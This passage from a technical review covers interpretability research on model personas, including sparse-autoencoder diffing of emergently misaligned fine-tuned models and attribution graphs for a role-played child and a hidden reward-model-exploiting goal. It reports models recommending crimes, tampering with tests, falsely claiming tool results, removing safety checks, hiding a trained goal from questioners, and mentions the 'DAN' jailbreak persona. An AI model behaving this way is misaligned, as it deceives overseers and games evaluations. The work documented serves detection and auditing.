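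The features that mattered most to the model's predictions were often the least likely to reappear when the SAE was retrained. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, a few enormous values that appear at certain tokens and make the activation vectors vary mostly along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature or with several that partly cancel, and each run learns a different set. The two Gemma 2 models they tested were much less affected, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 shared between runs. They didn't retrain SAEs for Gemma 3, but they found that in Gemma Scope 2 the error outside the dominant direction is about twice what the usual score suggests.

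Danilov and colleagues didn't select features by their importance to the model's predictions, so the worst of these figures may not apply to their features. But massive activations occur together with attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. They chose the boundary positions partly because such tokens may store information for later use. If Gemma 3 has massive activations at those positions, some boundary features could be products of a particular dictionary's training run. Repeating the selection with a second dictionary for the same model would show whether they are. The Llama study is their closest equivalent to this test, and it supports claims about classes of features better than claims about individual features.

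Danilov and colleagues also did not trace connections between features. They describe how personas develop from layer 9 to layer 22 by comparing three separate lists of features, and it is unknown whether feature 133 contributes to Poppy's childlike tone at layer 17. The transcoders that McDougall and colleagues released could help to find out.

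## Selecting features for a persona brought out by fine-tuning

Model diffing avoids false positives from the wording of role prompts, because the model gets the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning produces its own false positives. A model trained on bad medical advice also learns to write about medicine and to match the length and format of its training examples, which changes the activations of features unrelated to its persona.

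### Emergent misalignment

Most of the published work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any one field also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a model trained on wrong car advice. Asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

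To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and used GPT-4o to identify answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. The misalignment score is the percentage of such answers.

Two of their findings suggest that the model learns a kind of speaker rather than a long list of bad answers. First, emergent misalignment also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer, which carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has. Second, the retrained o3-mini sometimes took on another identity in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak prompt meant to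 get around a model's safety training.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by model diffing. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The SAE has 2.1 million features and uses TopK with k = 64. They chose pre-training text because they expected the representations behind this kind of generalisation to form during pre-training. They used the same SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning, so a feature means the same thing in both, but the SAE can't contain a feature that fine-tuning created.

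They ran both models on the 44 prompts, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message, and subtracted:

Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i after fine-tuning) − (mean activation before)

They did this for nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features by their average Δ. A feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest average rise. They kept the top 1,000 features for the next stage.

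In that stage, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, adding it at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, and graded the replies. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. Ten features stood out, and subtracting them from the misaligned models also reduced misalignment. They interpreted these ten only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activate each one most. This order is a strength of the procedure because they didn't have to choose features by guessing which labels sound evil.

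| Feature | Label | Rank when only the fine-tuning data are available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| 249 | Understatement | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | 316 |
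| 573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The last column gives the rankings Wang and colleagues got when they replaced the 44 prompts with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. They did this because the prompts came from people who already knew about the misbehaviour, whereas an auditor of a new model may not know what to ask. The toxic feature and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read through. An auditor would still need a test that detects the misbehaviour to determine which of those features cause it.

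### Feature 10, the "toxic persona"

Feature 10 was the strongest of the ten at making GPT-4o misaligned. Wang and colleagues base its name on several kinds of evidence. In web text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen in 1941 joking about the buildings they had shot at, and a schemer in fan fiction who plans to trick the hero into marriage. In conversations with chatbots, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users describe as offensive. Its direction is closest to the output tokens for words such as "killing" and "executions". When Wang and colleagues steer GPT-4o with the feature, the model answers like a comically evil character who wishes for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

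They also tested whether the feature responds specifically to personas, since many jailbreaks don't involve one (a user may claim to be doing historical research). From a collection of 15,000 jailbreak prompts, they separated those that describe a transgressive persona for the model to adopt. The feature's peak activation distinguished these from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak activates the feature more than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison set, so random guessing would score 0.5.

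This is good evidence that the feature represents something more specific than rule-breaking. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents a toxic persona, because neither comparison set consisted of harmless role-play. The pirate and the elderly sailor from the invented table would be the right controls. If they also activated feature 10, the feature would represent something closer to "speaking in character" than to a toxic persona.

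To find out why fine-tuning on bad car advice activates a feature for villains, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with that feature (feature 10) and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating this feature is therefore enough to make the wrong answers more probable, so fine-tuning can lower its loss by strengthening it. The model also picks up the villain's other habits because the same feature produces them.

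Feature 10 doesn't account for the whole persona. Steering with it makes the model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't increase factual errors. Steering with the sarcasm and satire feature does increase them. Models trained on obviously wrong advice strongly activate that feature and the feature for sarcasm in fiction, and they give more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice activate the understatement feature more. None of the fine-tuned models' misbehavior quite matched what any single feature produces. So "the misaligned persona" is probably a family of related speakers, and the training data affect which of them the model resembles.

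### A rise at 5% wrong answers

The average rise in feature 10's activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Wang and colleagues had used nine of those misaligned models to find the feature, so this isn't an independent test. Two other experiments come closer to being independent.

In one experiment, they mixed correct and incorrect training answers in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Feature 10 had already risen substantially at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. They propose using such features as an early warning. The rise at 5% could reflect a slight tendency to misbehave that 44 prompts are too few to reveal, or it could be a false alarm, with the feature simply registering that some of the training answers were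 bad.

The other experiment supports the more worrying reading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats by tampering with the tests meant to check it. This model also scored 0% for misalignment, but feature 10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest code, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. In this case, other tests did find that the model more often claimed results from tools it couldn't use, removed safety checks when they got in the way of its task, and invented facts about events after its training.

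A feature can also stay more active than it was before fine-tuning, even after the behaviour has mostly disappeared. Retraining the insecure-code model on correct health advice cut its misalignment score from about 15% to 0.5% within 35 steps, but feature 10's activation didn't return to its original level.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and they had prompts that elicited it and a grader that could detect it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes in the model, and the base model's dictionary still fitted. It might not fit after long post-training on many tasks. For that situation they suggest crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several models or layers at once. A persona with milder traits, such as a slightly more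 deferential Assistant, would be harder in most of these respects.

### The features that fell

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used the same dictionary to examine the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. He added these features back to the misaligned models to see whether that would restore good behaviour.

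It did for several. Most of the ten strongest features respond to answers in question-and-answer text or to advice (practical, strategic, sympathetic), as one would expect of features for a helpful assistant. One exception responds to sad news.

The feature that fell furthest, numbered −1, was also the most effective to restore. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while restoring the other nine made replies less coherent. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Among web pages, it is most active on instructional and explanatory ones. In a chat, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other feature in the dictionary is as active. Adding it makes replies clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them creative and whimsical. When the model answers the same questions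 as the assistant and as the user, the feature ranks ninth in how much more active it is on the assistant's answers.

That last result comes closest to testing specificity, because the questions are the same and only the speaker changes. The successful restoration is harder to interpret, because pushing almost any model strongly towards instructional prose may make it write harmless advice, whether or not losing this feature caused the misalignment.

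Dupré la Tour also tried the reverse, subtracting the features that had fallen from the original GPT-4o. Many of those that were best at removing misalignment had little ability to cause it, whereas the features that had risen could both cause and remove it. He concludes that the toxic and sarcastic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. This makes sense if losing the usual Assistant manner makes a model less constrained but not evil, and something else still has to determine which persona is speaking.

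He speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. This may not hold for personas assigned by prompt, since the janitor, teacher, robot and dog kept a core of Assistant features. Prompting and fine-tuning might therefore bring out the same character in different ways, but nobody seems to have compared them using one character in one model.

### Open-weight models

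GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partially replicated them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To select features, they instead took the average activation vector at the last token before the reply, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and looked for the features whose directions were most similar to this difference. In each model they picked ten features for things such as evil jailbreak personas, psychological manipulation and fictional villains. Setting all ten to zero reduced misalignment considerably but didn't eliminate it.

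Activation of the same features also rose, though less, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, so part of the rise must come from the fine-tuning itself. This is a reason not to use the original model as the only baseline.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed the baseline accordingly. They fine-tuned each model twice in the same field, once on harmful answers and once on good ones, and compared the two versions. This comparison largely cancels out features that rise because the model has learned to discuss, for example, medicine. They did this for medical, legal and security advice in four models, took the 200 features that rose most in each field, and chose about 30 per model whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Then they steered the version trained on good answers with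 each feature. The rates below are the share of 240 answers that a grader judged both misaligned and coherent, and the steering results include only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
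| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62% comes from steering with a feature for "evil" or "uncensored" jailbreak personas, similar to GPT-4o's feature 10. This is well above what fine-tuning achieved, so the feature can clearly have a strong effect on behaviour. But steering at full strength on every token is a much cruder change than fine-tuning, and the figure is of little use for estimating how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on this feature.

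Subtracting a feature that rose in fine-tuning can also remove misalignment even when adding it causes little. Adding a Gemma 3 feature for science-fiction scenarios about artificial intelligence to the well-behaved model produced only 4% misalignment, but subtracting it from the medical model reduced misalignment from 35% to 4%. The division into drivers and protectors is therefore less clear here than in GPT-4o. Restoring features that had fallen worked well again, with a Llama feature for claims to be an assistant lowering the medical model's misalignment rate from 23% to under 2%.

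Vetter and colleagues ranked features by how much they had risen and found no correlation, across the four models, between a feature's rank and its effect when steered. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise, for example, had the fourth- or fifth-largest rise in all three fields, but steering with it never produced more than about 10% misalignment. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th, yet steering with it produced more than 30%.

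In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top-200 lists. The best coherent rate averaged 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had chosen by label. Choosing by label therefore helped a good deal, but it limited their selection to features that sounded relevant, so they would have missed a cause whose label seemed unrelated.

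### Why the largest change need not be the cause

A feature can rise a lot without contributing to misbehaviour. It may reflect something harmless in the training answers, like their layout. Most of the top 200 features in Vetter and colleagues' lists concerned conversation structure, particular tokens and other things with no obvious connection to alignment. A feature may also be a by-product that later layers hardly use. And because the ranking compares raw activations, a feature that goes from 10 to 12 outranks one that goes from 0 to 1, even if the second affects the next word far more.

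Steering shows which features have an effect, but it requires many graded replies per feature, so testing all two million is infeasible. Only the top 1,000 features in the ranking are tested, which can leave out the ones that cause the behavior. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) replaces the ranking with an estimate of each feature's causal effect. The method needs only one model to select features, so it doesn't require comparing models from before and after fine-tuning.

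Let a be the residual-stream vector at one token of the prompt, d the feature's direction (taken to have length 1) and ā the average of such vectors over many prompts. Let L be the loss on a particular reply, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If a feature helped to produce the reply, removing the feature should make the reply less probable and so increase L. Mean ablation is one way to remove it. The component of a along d changes from its actual value, a·d, to its average value, ā·d, and everything else in a stays as it was. The effect on the loss is

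ΔL = L(with ā·d) − L(with a·d)

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. The shortcut is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near its present value. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. The slope along the feature's direction is then g·d. Mean ablation moves the component by (ā − a)·d, so the loss changes by approximately slope times distance:

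ΔL ≈ (g·d)((ā − a)·d) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d) = δ

This δ is the attribution score. One backward pass gives g, and after that each feature costs only a few dot products.

Suppose g·d = −0.2, so that more of the feature means a lower loss, and the feature's component is 3 above average. Then δ = −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6. Setting the component to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and reduce the reply's probability to e^−0.6, or about 55%, of its original value. Suppose a second feature has the same slope but is inactive, as it usually is, so its component is about average and its δ is about 0. This feature could have promoted the reply but didn't, yet a ranking by gradient alone would have ranked the two features equally.

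The score can also pick out a feature that normally makes malicious replies less likely but is less active than usual. Suppose an assistant feature is 2 below its average and has a slope of −0.2 for a malicious reply. Then δ = −0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and returning the feature to its average would make the malicious reply less likely. This works only if the average comes from text on which the feature is normally active.

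The straight-line assumption fails when the feature's effect has levelled off. For example, if the loss falls from 2 to 0.1 as the component rises from 0 to 2 and is flat after that, the slope at a component of 3 is zero. δ is therefore zero too, although ablating the component to 0 would raise the loss by 1.9. Dupré la Tour and Mossing mention refinements such as integrated gradients, which average the slope over the path from the baseline to the actual value, but they use the simple version.

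The score also simplifies by using the component of a along d instead of the activation that the SAE assigns. This matters for personas with several similar features. In the toy dictionary earlier, the vector had a component of 1.6 along "archaic English", but the SAE set that feature to zero and explained the whole vector with "pirate talk". This score would treat archaic English as present and could give it credit.

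### Pairs of replies to one prompt

A high δ may only mean that a feature helps the model to write English or to answer the question at all. Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore sample two replies to the same prompt from the same model, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the scores. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, because the model reads the prompt before it writes either reply. Only the gradients differ. With g for the misaligned reply and g′ for the aligned one, the difference is

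δ − δ′ = (g′·d − g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Suppose the feature with the score of 0.6 has a slope of −0.2 for the misaligned reply and −0.19 for the aligned one. The difference between its two scores is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so it helps both replies almost equally. Another feature is 2 above average, with slopes of −0.1 and +0.1. It scores only 0.2 for the misaligned reply, but the difference between its scores is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it moves to the top. Averaging over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs removes much of what is specific to one prompt or reply. Since the scores come from prompt tokens, the method misses features that become active only during the reply.

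Dupré la Tour and Mossing tried this on two behaviours. In their main case, the model had learned to give wrong health information and had become broadly misaligned. They sampled 35 pairs of replies from it and took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The output tokens closest to these features include "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". In the other case, the model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs.

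In both cases the researchers steered with the top 100 features by attribution and, for comparison, the top 100 by activation change. More of the attribution features could increase or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Steering is a reasonably independent check because it generates new replies instead of estimating the probability of old ones. Attribution's advantage is unsurprising, since only the attribution ranking used examples of the behaviour. The researchers expect this advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, where more of the changed features would be irrelevant.

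The same feature came first in both cases. When they steered an aligned model, it also had the strongest effect of any feature in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40% (apparently percentage points). They call it the "provocative" feature. It is most active on long, heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary text. It is surprising that flattering a user's beliefs and wishing harm on humanity share a strong cause. This is a warning for anyone looking for a persona-specific feature, because this one can cause both behaviours and so isn't specific to either. It seems to represent something closer to a tone of voice than to a character.

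The method could also work for prompted roles. A model playing a pirate sometimes slips back into the Assistant persona, and pairs of replies in and out of character would provide the contrast the method needs. Attribution graphs use a related calculation for the connections between features.

### Which documents activate these features

If fine-tuning strengthens features that already exist, they must come from pre-training. Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text these features correspond to. The developers of the four models haven't published the training data, so the researchers substituted one million web documents from an open pre-training collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked these documents by average activation for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, and read the top 1,000.

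Some features, especially the Gemma 3 jailbreak persona, were most active on descriptions of villains, often from fan sites. Others responded to domination and coercion, including first-person accounts by victims of abuse. The sarcasm features had no particular topic. For some features, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents, which shared a mocking or cynical manner instead. A filter that removed harmful topics from pre-training data would therefore miss much of what activates these features. High activation shows only a resemblance, so it does not establish that the documents taught the models the features.

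They then fine-tuned the models on the documents. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the model misaligned. For three of the features, they removed web clutter from the texts and paired each with a matching user question. Training on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misalignment, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs inspired by randomly chosen documents produced about 4% under the same conditions. So misalignment depends on both the villainous content and the form in which it is presented.

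Wang and colleagues had found something similar. Models that they fine-tuned on human-written data, including wrong answers to maths questions, barely activated feature 10 and gave misaligned answers mainly when they had become incoherent. The maths data were already in question-and-answer form, so that format alone may not be enough to activate the feature. But people who get maths wrong usually aren't malicious, so the wrong answers may not have pointed to a malicious persona. Human-written answers that are deliberately harmful would be a better test.

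Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the Assistant's role, and that synthetic answers are an efficient way to point to it. Studies that find the persona by examining a misaligned model can't fully establish this, because the fine-tuning may have shaped what they found. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then compares interventions on them with interventions on random sets of the same size.

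*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival account, in which the model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Its behavioural tests measure how much answers to a moral values questionnaire vary between assigned personas and within each one, before and after training on insecure code. If this account is right, the toxic persona feature would be only part of the change, and the features that distinguish a janitor from a teacher should also separate them less well after fine-tuning. Comparing only the model's default persona before and after fine-tuning can't detect that.

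## Tracing an attribution graph for a reply in character

An attribution graph shows some of the steps by which an instruction like "You are a preschool student" changes a reply many tokens later. A list of persona features doesn't show these steps, though it helps researchers decide where to look in the model. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. Few graphs of personas have been published. One concerns a child that Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to play, and another concerns a hidden goal that training had attached to the Assistant. Both were built with the method that Ameisen and colleagues described in March 2025.

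### An exact copy of the model for one prompt

The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace every MLP in the model with transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model that runs on these features alone only roughly approximates the original. With the largest transcoder for the research model, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of test prompts.

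They therefore add error nodes. For every layer and token position, they record the difference between the MLP's output on this prompt and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant. With attention patterns and normalisation also frozen, this gives the local replacement model, which reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given prompt, because the errors are specific to it. An exact match also doesn't guarantee that the original model reaches its output by the same steps, so researchers have to test that separately.

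An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. If the strongest input to a persona feature is an error node, you can't trace that input any further back. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A persona that writes in heavy dialect or invented slang might cause the same problem, since transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data.

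### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the weight in its simplest form, for transcoders that write to one layer only:

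w(s→t) = d(s)ᵀ J e(t)

Here d(s) is the source's decoder vector, which the feature writes to the residual stream, and e(t) is the target's encoder vector, which the target responds to. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries a signal from the source to the target. If both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, J changes nothing and the weight is the dot product of d(s) and e(t). With a cross-layer transcoder, the source writes to several layers, and the weight is the sum over those before the target.

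Suppose a model has been told to be a preschool student and its reply begins with "I". Three nodes matter: a "preschool" feature in the system prompt with an activation of 2, a "child speaking" feature at the last token before the reply, and the output "I". The weights are 1.5 from "preschool" to "child speaking", 0.5 from "child speaking" to "I", and 0.25 directly from "preschool" to "I".

The preschool feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to child speaking and an error node contributes 1, so child speaking has an activation of 4. Child speaking then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the logit of "I", the score that the model converts into a probability. The preschool feature also adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to this logit directly, for a total of 2.5. Its indirect contribution is the product along the path through child speaking, 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it accounts for 2 of the 2.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from the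 error node through child speaking.

The weight of 1.5 depends partly on how strongly attention heads at the later token attend to the system prompt. If they attended half as strongly, the edge would be 1.5 instead of 3, and a graph with frozen attention couldn't explain the difference. Ameisen and colleagues show how this can leave out the most important part of an explanation, using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

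### From thousands of nodes to a diagram

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total input to its target, so that each node's inputs become shares that add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

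B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on.

In the example, child speaking receives 75% of its input from preschool and 25% from the error node, and "I" receives 80% of its input from child speaking and 20% from preschool. The influence of preschool on "I" is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Child speaking also has an influence of 0.8, and the error node has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The procedure ranks nodes by influence, keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total, and then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it, so the researcher has to check the signs afterwards.

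Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. In the example it is 0.8, if the preschool feature gets all its input from tokens. The completeness score is the share of all incoming edges that don't come from error nodes, with each receiving node weighted by its influence, so it gives partial credit to paths that start at an error node. The output and the preschool feature have no error input, and the child speaking feature gets 25% of its input from errors, so completeness is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 2.6, or about 0.92. Nodes removed by pruning also count as errors.

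Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing, so researchers group related features into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Haiku's transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. A "child speaking" node in a published diagram is likewise probably several features, and a different subset of them may be active on another prompt.

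They group nodes by hand, aiming for members that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. When calculating the edge between two groups, they give less weight to members that mainly repeat what other members provide. Suppose a group has two child features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, half of it from preschool features. The second gets 80% of its input from the first and 20% from preschool features. A plain average of the two preschool shares would put the edge at 0.35. Weighting each member by its share of outside input gives (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.45.

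### A preschool student and the square root of 27

Isaac Kauvar applied the method to a prompted persona in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Kauvar used a system prompt to tell Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, that it was a preschool student and should answer directly. When asked for the square root of 27, the model replied "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups" and suggested playing with blocks or colouring. It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no system prompt or was told that it was a graduate student.

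The path that Kauvar traced begins with features for the words "preschool student" and continues to features for children of preschool age, although the prompt mentions neither an age nor the word "child". It then leads to features for speaking as a child. Some of these are active on text in which a child speaks, and others on text in which the Assistant plays a role on request. These features activate "I don't know", even though Haiku can answer the question when it isn't playing the child.

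In the last step, a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" strengthens the path to "I don't know" along with the preschool features. The comparisons Kauvar reports make this feature's role fairly clear.

| Persona | Question | Difficulty feature | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool student | √27 | Active | "I don't know!" |
| Graduate student | √27 | Active | Correct answer |
| Preschool student | √25 | Inactive | Answers the question |
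| Preschool student | √25 | Steered upwards | More likely to refuse |

Haiku refuses when the child persona and the difficulty feature are both present, but neither is enough alone. A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose the "I don't know" feature needs an input of 3 to activate, and the child features and the difficulty feature supply 2 each. The graph would attribute half of the total input of 4 to each, but removing either would leave an input of 2 and switch "I don't know" off completely. Edge values therefore don't reliably predict the effect of removing a node, at least when the target is near its threshold.

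Kauvar also steered with the first feature on the path, at three times its strength, on every token of a different prompt that asked Haiku its age. Haiku normally responds that it is Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, but with this steering it responded "I'm 5 years old!"

This is good evidence for the causal claim that the feature can bring out a child persona. But it doesn't test the path in the graph, because the question about age contains no difficult problem and the reply isn't "I don't know". The experiment with the square root of 25 comes closer, since it changes one input to the path and the refusals follow. A test of the connection itself would suppress the preschool features while holding the child-speaking features fixed, as in the pirate example.

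The graduate student is the only other persona in the comparison. Comparing the two shows that not every system prompt of the form "You are a student" leads to the refusal, but it can't show which parts of the path are specific to the child. The features for the Assistant playing a role on request would probably also be active for other personas, such as the graduate student or a pirate. A grandmother who never went to school would be a useful comparison, because the model could answer "I don't know" in her role without any of the features for children.

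The graph may also omit part of the mechanism, since it contains only active features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haiku's features for the Assistant activate features for being unable to answer, and that recognising a familiar name or question suppresses the latter. Playing a child might interfere with that suppression, so that the model returns to its default of "I don't know". The important feature would then be an inactive "known answer" feature, which has no node in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues handle this by running a matched pair of prompts and adding features that were active on at least one of them. The graduate-student prompt could serve as the second prompt in the pair.

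The note draws on a single attribution graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these monthly updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It is still the most direct published attempt to trace a prompted persona, and it suggests a simple structure in which a feature for who is speaking combines with a feature for the situation.

### A hidden goal attached to the Assistant

The second case is structured similarly but concerns the default persona. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a separate network that scores answers by imitating human ratings. Anthropic reports that Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented biases, errors that such reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. Training had also penalised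 it for mentioning any of this when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pre-training text, including the invented documents. One feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the biases. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active for only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases is about poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain sentences.

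They then traced a graph for each of three replies.

| Request | Habit the reward model supposedly likes | Directly trained? | Token traced | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | "And", where the extra rhyme begins | Probability of the rhyme falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Top law schools | Telling the user to call 9-1-1 | No | The first word after the answer proper | Advice to call 9-1-1 falls from 42% to 6% of 50 samples |
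| The best soup ingredient | Adding chocolate to recipes | Yes | "Chocolate" | The answer becomes "vegetables" |

In the graphs for the poem and the law schools, the bias features get most of their input from features for conversations between a human and an assistant, or for AI. Together with features for the subject (poetry or law), they activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished, with openings such as "And now" or "Remember". In response to the law question, the model also urged the user to vote in 56% of samples, another habit it had been trained in directly. Suppressing the bias features reduced this rate to zero.

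In the soup graph, by contrast, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Stronger paths come from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which have no obvious reason to promote chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training on this habit also created a shortcut from recipes to chocolate that bypasses the goal. The same persona can therefore have one habit that depends on a general goal and another that depends mostly on a learned shortcut, so a researcher who traced only the soup reply would wrongly conclude that the goal hardly matters.

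The suppression results are strong for the two untrained habits, because the model's output changed substantially in the predicted direction. Suppressing the same number of unrelated features would show how much of this change any disturbance of similar size would cause. An extra rhyme at the end of a poem is optional, so it might be among the first things to disappear when something disturbs the model.

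It is less certain whether the features belong to the Assistant or to the conversation format. The control compared conversations with plain sentences that had no conversation format, so it doesn't distinguish the Assistant from a pirate whom the Assistant plays in the same format. The janitor, teacher, robot and dog in Gemma kept a core of Assistant features, so the pirate might keep the hidden goal as well. Testing this would take only a system prompt and a count of how often the features are active.

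Lindsey and colleagues suggest auditing a model's ingrained traits by looking for features that are active in every conversation, although they already knew this model's goal. Anthropic later built a similar model and again found a feature for exploiting reward-model biases, but it ran no blind test and was unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors discover the goal.

### Which token to trace

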